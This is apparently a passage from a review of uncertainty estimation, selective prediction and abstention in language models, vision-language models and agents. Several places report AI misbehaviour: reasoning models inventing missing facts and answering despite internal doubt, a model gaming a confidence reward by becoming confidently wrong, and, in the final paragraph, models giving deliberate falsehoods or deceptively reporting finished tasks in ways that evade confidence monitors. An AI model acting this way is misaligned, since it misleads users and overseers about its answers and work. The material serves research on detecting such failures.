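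Fazla and colleagues left out methods that need training, reasoning that hospitals usually can't retrain a model they buy. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested such training by fine-tuning two of the same models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state their confidence more accurately. They ran versions of each training question with a black image or different wrong options, and trained the model to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell. The AUROC of MedGemma-4B's stated confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.93 on new questions from the collection used for training, and from 0.53 to 0.64 on a collection it had not trained on. After training, the AUROC was only 0.51 on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions of which the model got 23% right.

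## What a confidence threshold catches: uncertainty as a safety signal

Selective prediction sets a threshold on an uncertainty estimate, and cases above it go to a person or get no answer. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't directly show how well any one of them works.

### A threshold on 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the operator accepts that 10% of the right answers will go to a reviewer unnecessarily. Under Salgado's assumption of two normal curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, the number of errors caught at an AUROC of 0.80 follows in three steps:

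1. Since AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2), d is 1.19.
2. The threshold that 10% of right answers exceed lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average.
3. The share of wrong answers above that threshold is Φ(1.19 − 1.28), or 46%, which is 93 of the 200.

| AUROC | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36 | 164 | 31% | 81% |
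| 0.70 | 59 | 141 | 42% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 93 | 107 | 54% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 60 | 64% | 92% |

The model was already 80% accurate, so an AUROC of 0.60 raises accuracy by about one percentage point and requires 116 reviews. At an AUROC of 0.80 the gain is substantial, but more than half of the errors still pass the threshold.

A stricter threshold catches more errors but requires the operator to refer many more cases. To make the remaining answers 95% accurate, the operator would have to refer about 320 of the 1,000 cases if the AUROC is 0.90 and about 620 if it is 0.80. At an AUROC of 0.60, the operator would have to refer almost all of them.

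The best threshold depends on how much errors and reviews cost. If a reviewer would fix any error, an answer is worth referring when its probability of being wrong times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth referring. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. If the reviewing budget is fixed, it is enough to rank answers well by how likely they are to be wrong.

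### When the questions change

A threshold chosen on one set of questions can fail on another even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose users start asking harder questions, so that 500 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, but the distributions of confidence scores for right and wrong answers don't change. At an AUROC of 0.80, the old threshold still catches 46% of the errors. But it lets through 450 right answers and 268 wrong ones, so the accuracy of the answers given falls from 87% to 63%.

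The scores can also shift. If a new subject lowers every uncertainty score by one standard deviation, the ranking doesn't change, but the old threshold catches only about 28 of the original 200 errors instead of 93.

Conformal prediction can set a threshold with a guaranteed minimum chance of catching a mistake. The operator collects known mistakes and places the threshold so that at least 90% of them score above it, with a small correction for sample size. A new mistake from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and at an AUROC of 0.80 this threshold would also flag 54% of the right answers. The guarantee also no longer applies if the source changes. After the one-standard-deviation shift, the threshold would catch 61% of mistakes.

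Even if prediction sets are guaranteed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, a system that answers only when its set has one option may be right less often, as Ye and colleagues' results for InternLM-7B showed.

Researchers often don't test uncertainty methods on data unlike those used for fitting. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 uncertainty methods for language models. Of the 19 that learn from marked answers, only 10 came with such a test. Devic and colleagues also warn that conformal guarantees usually fail when the data change. The guarantees failed in this way when Azad and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on another.

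### Do models decline when they should?

A model can also decline to answer on its own, by saying that it doesn't know or asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others leave out essential information, as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

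The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. It ranged from nearly all on a set of well-known unknowns to almost none on a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Training models to reason made them decline less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which developers had built them, and found abstention 24% lower on average. The drop extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. For three of the test sets, the researchers had made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Giving one of these models, s1.1, more room to think raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged on one set of maths problems and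 lowered it on another. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

The reasoning text contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers, which suggests that the models sometimes detected the problem and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about reasoning models and unsolvable problems. A likely cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. In Tülu 3, a model family whose developers released a copy after each training stage, abstention fell at the stage that used such rewards.

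The comparison of reasoning and chat models rests on only two pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter model was used to classify responses as declining or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding. It compared six open reasoning models with their chat versions, using a prompt that warned of missing information. The reasoning models again declined less reliably than the chat versions, relative to how well they answered the answerable questions. They also declined less reliably than the 83 people in a companion study.

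The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four of them with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

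VLMs that receive instructions for robots have a similar problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, and 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. Higher reasoning settings made GPT 5.4 decline less often.

### Rewarding a fallback

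Developers can also build the threshold into training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for declining, with c between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below c.

This reward is hard to train on directly. In a maze task, a standard training method made the model take the safe exit every time for all tested values of c from 0.3 upwards. Once a model always declines, it produces no successes from which to learn. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

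(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to attempt some answers.

On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model answered every problem at c = 0, accuracy among the answers given rose from about 21% to about 67%. The method also produced more right answers and a lower error rate than training a model to state calibrated confidence and then applying a threshold. These language-model tests used small Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

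### Telling a VLM that it may decline

Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to get a model to reject images that fit none of its categories. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) asked six VLMs to sort images into fixed categories and added a line to the prompt allowing the answer "unknown". One test used 1,800 photographs that belonged to ten everyday categories and 1,200 that didn't. Another used 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), half of them normal, and 500 drawings of random lines. In the table, recall is the share of out-of-place images that a model rejected, and precision is the share of rejected images that were out of place.

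| Model | Photographs: precision / recall | ECGs: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.31 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.96 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.36 / 1.00 |

The newer models did very well on photographs. On ECGs, GPT-4o mini rejected all 500 drawings, but it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real recordings (a precision of 0.36). A clinic would gain little from such rejections. Two of the smaller Qwen models did much better, so not all general-purpose VLMs fail this way.

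Results were similarly good on noisy photographs. When the prompt let the models reject unclear images, they rejected more as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher. Wang and Nalisnick also ranked photographs of galaxies by how much volunteers had disagreed about each galaxy's shape. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose, and here letting the models reject images recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

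They also found a way to anticipate this failure without marked answers. They had a model write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed in meaning. The captions varied more for noisier photographs, and more for rejected images than for accepted ones. For galaxies, the variation stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed, apparently because the models lacked the knowledge needed to detect ambiguous images. A similar lack of knowledge may also contribute to the failures in Fazla and colleagues' clinical stress test.

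A confidence threshold can catch far fewer unanswerable questions than prompting a model to check the evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images and documents, one threshold caught only 14 of 253 unanswerable questions because the scores clustered near the top of the range. Prompting a model to first identify what evidence was present and what was missing led it to decline 63% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 83% in another. But it scored only 64% and 46% on the answerable questions, so it was sometimes too cautious.

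### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as searching, running a tool or changing a file. A warning after the last step may come too late, and repeated sampling is often impossible because actions such as sending a message take effect every time they are run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed.

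Their longest tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of 512 runs and Llama 3.1 8B completed 32% of 416. The researchers compared three ways of predicting the outcome at each step: the agent's stated chance of success, the product of its stated confidence in each action so far, and the step count alone.

| Predictor | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
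|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Counting steps works because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit. The stated chance of success did worse than step counting for both models, and Llama's tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Pooling all the steps may explain part of this, because failing runs contribute more late steps and stated confidence seems to have risen as the runs went on. That would lower the pooled AUROC even if stated confidence ranked runs correctly at any given step.

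Both models' overconfidence in the late steps is clear without AUROC. Over the first ten steps, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low. Over the last ten, it was 42 points too high, and Llama's was 83 points too high. A single average across all steps would have hidden much of Qwen's change, because the early underestimates would partly cancel the later overestimates.

In the simulation, runs first went wrong about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated an average of about 85% confidence in the mistaken action. The agent later undid the damage in roughly six of ten such runs, but at most one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent on recovery.

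The results differed on HotpotQA, where agents search for facts to answer a question and usually finish in three steps. For Qwen2.5-32B, the stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.59 and the step count had 0.56, but the difference was not reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen but was overconfident at every step. Its stated chances still ranked runs better than the step count, which was no better than guessing on such short runs. Lin and colleagues did not test a frontier model on the 50-step task.

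Results were similarly modest for customer-service agents. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated retail and telecom requests. Token-probability scores and stated confidence, each averaged over a conversation, gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69. At the upper end, the scores could help an operator choose which conversations to read first, but a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would still miss most failures.

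### From measuring uncertainty to using it

Systems increasingly act on uncertainty while they work. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys three such uses. In reasoning, a system can take a vote among several attempts and weight each by its confidence. If two attempts answer 12 with 40% confidence each and one answers 15 with 90%, a plain vote gives 12 and a weighted vote gives 15. In tool use, a model can draft an answer and run a search only if the draft is uncertain. In training, a system can give less weight to a reward when the reward model is unsure of it, or reward the model being trained for its own confidence.

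A model rewarded for confidence can earn the reward by becoming confidently wrong. Weighted voting has a related weakness, because it depends on separating right from wrong attempts at the same question, and the survey reports that a method with good overall calibration can still do this poorly. Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure how much a system improves when it acts on uncertainty, because most now test only whether the estimate predicts errors.

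Devic and colleagues make a similar case for systems that advise people. Of the 22 benchmarks in their review, 15 were multiple choice and none involved decisions with serious consequences. Only two met their three basic criteria for studying reliance on a model: a link to a real task, realistic inputs, and questions that people find hard. They want experiments that compare people who get no advice, people who get a model's advice, and people who see both the advice and the model's uncertainty.

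In the threshold example, the improvement depends on the reviewer's accuracy. At an AUROC of 0.80, the reviewer receives 93 wrong answers and 80 right ones. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones improves the total by 57 answers, whereas a perfect reviewer would improve it by 93. The review also cites an experiment in which people made better decisions with deliberately uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. That evidence comes from older kinds of predictive models, so it is a reason to run the experiments with language models but doesn't settle whether calibration helps.

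One objection to human studies is that they are slow and expensive, while benchmarks allow rapid progress. Devic and colleagues reply that deploying a tool that people learn to distrust is worse, and point to a hospital sepsis alert that performed poorly in use and lost clinicians' trust. AUROC and calibration can still screen out estimates that would fail in any setting. They are also enough for some automatic decisions, and Devic and colleagues accept them for selective prediction.

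Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, object to dividing uncertainty into epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible). In a conversation, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent does next. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, a model can reduce the uncertainty by asking which country they mean, but not if it must answer immediately.

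The definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. Suppose a model has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1 but can't determine which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum if the definition is based on how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if it is based on how many remain.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose that agents detect what the user left out, ask about it, and explain any remaining doubt in words, including the competing answers and what would decide between them. They accept that a number is more convenient when another program applies a threshold. Their proposal therefore complements selective prediction, and it addresses cases where sending the question to a reviewer would waste the reviewer's time because only the user has the missing detail.

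### Errors that look certain

Uncertainty estimates work best on errors where the model lacks knowledge and guesses, with its probability spread over several answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that mainstream methods measure only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so they miss repeated mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia every time. This criticism fits sampling methods better than P(True).

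Confident mistakes also limit what a threshold can achieve. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors are guesses with higher uncertainty than any right answer, and the other 80 have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as right answers. The AUROC is again 0.80. A threshold that flags 10% of the right answers now catches 128 errors, compared with 93 under normal curves. But the accuracy of the remaining answers cannot exceed 91%, because once all the guesses are gone, a stricter threshold removes right answers and confident mistakes in equal proportion. Under normal curves with the same AUROC, the operator could reach 95% by referring more cases.

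Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many errors a method detects at a low false-alarm rate, which AUROC alone doesn't show. Catching confident mistakes requires information from outside the model's answers, such as a reference source for a fact or a test for code.

A confidence threshold may not catch deliberate misbehaviour. A model trained or instructed to give a particular false answer may repeat it on every run with high token probabilities. Its stated confidence is part of the same output and can be false too. If a probe was trained and tested on ordinary mistakes, its AUROC doesn't estimate how well it would detect deliberate falsehoods. When an agent reports with high confidence that it has finished a task, an operator who suspects deception has to check the agent's logs and the files it changed.
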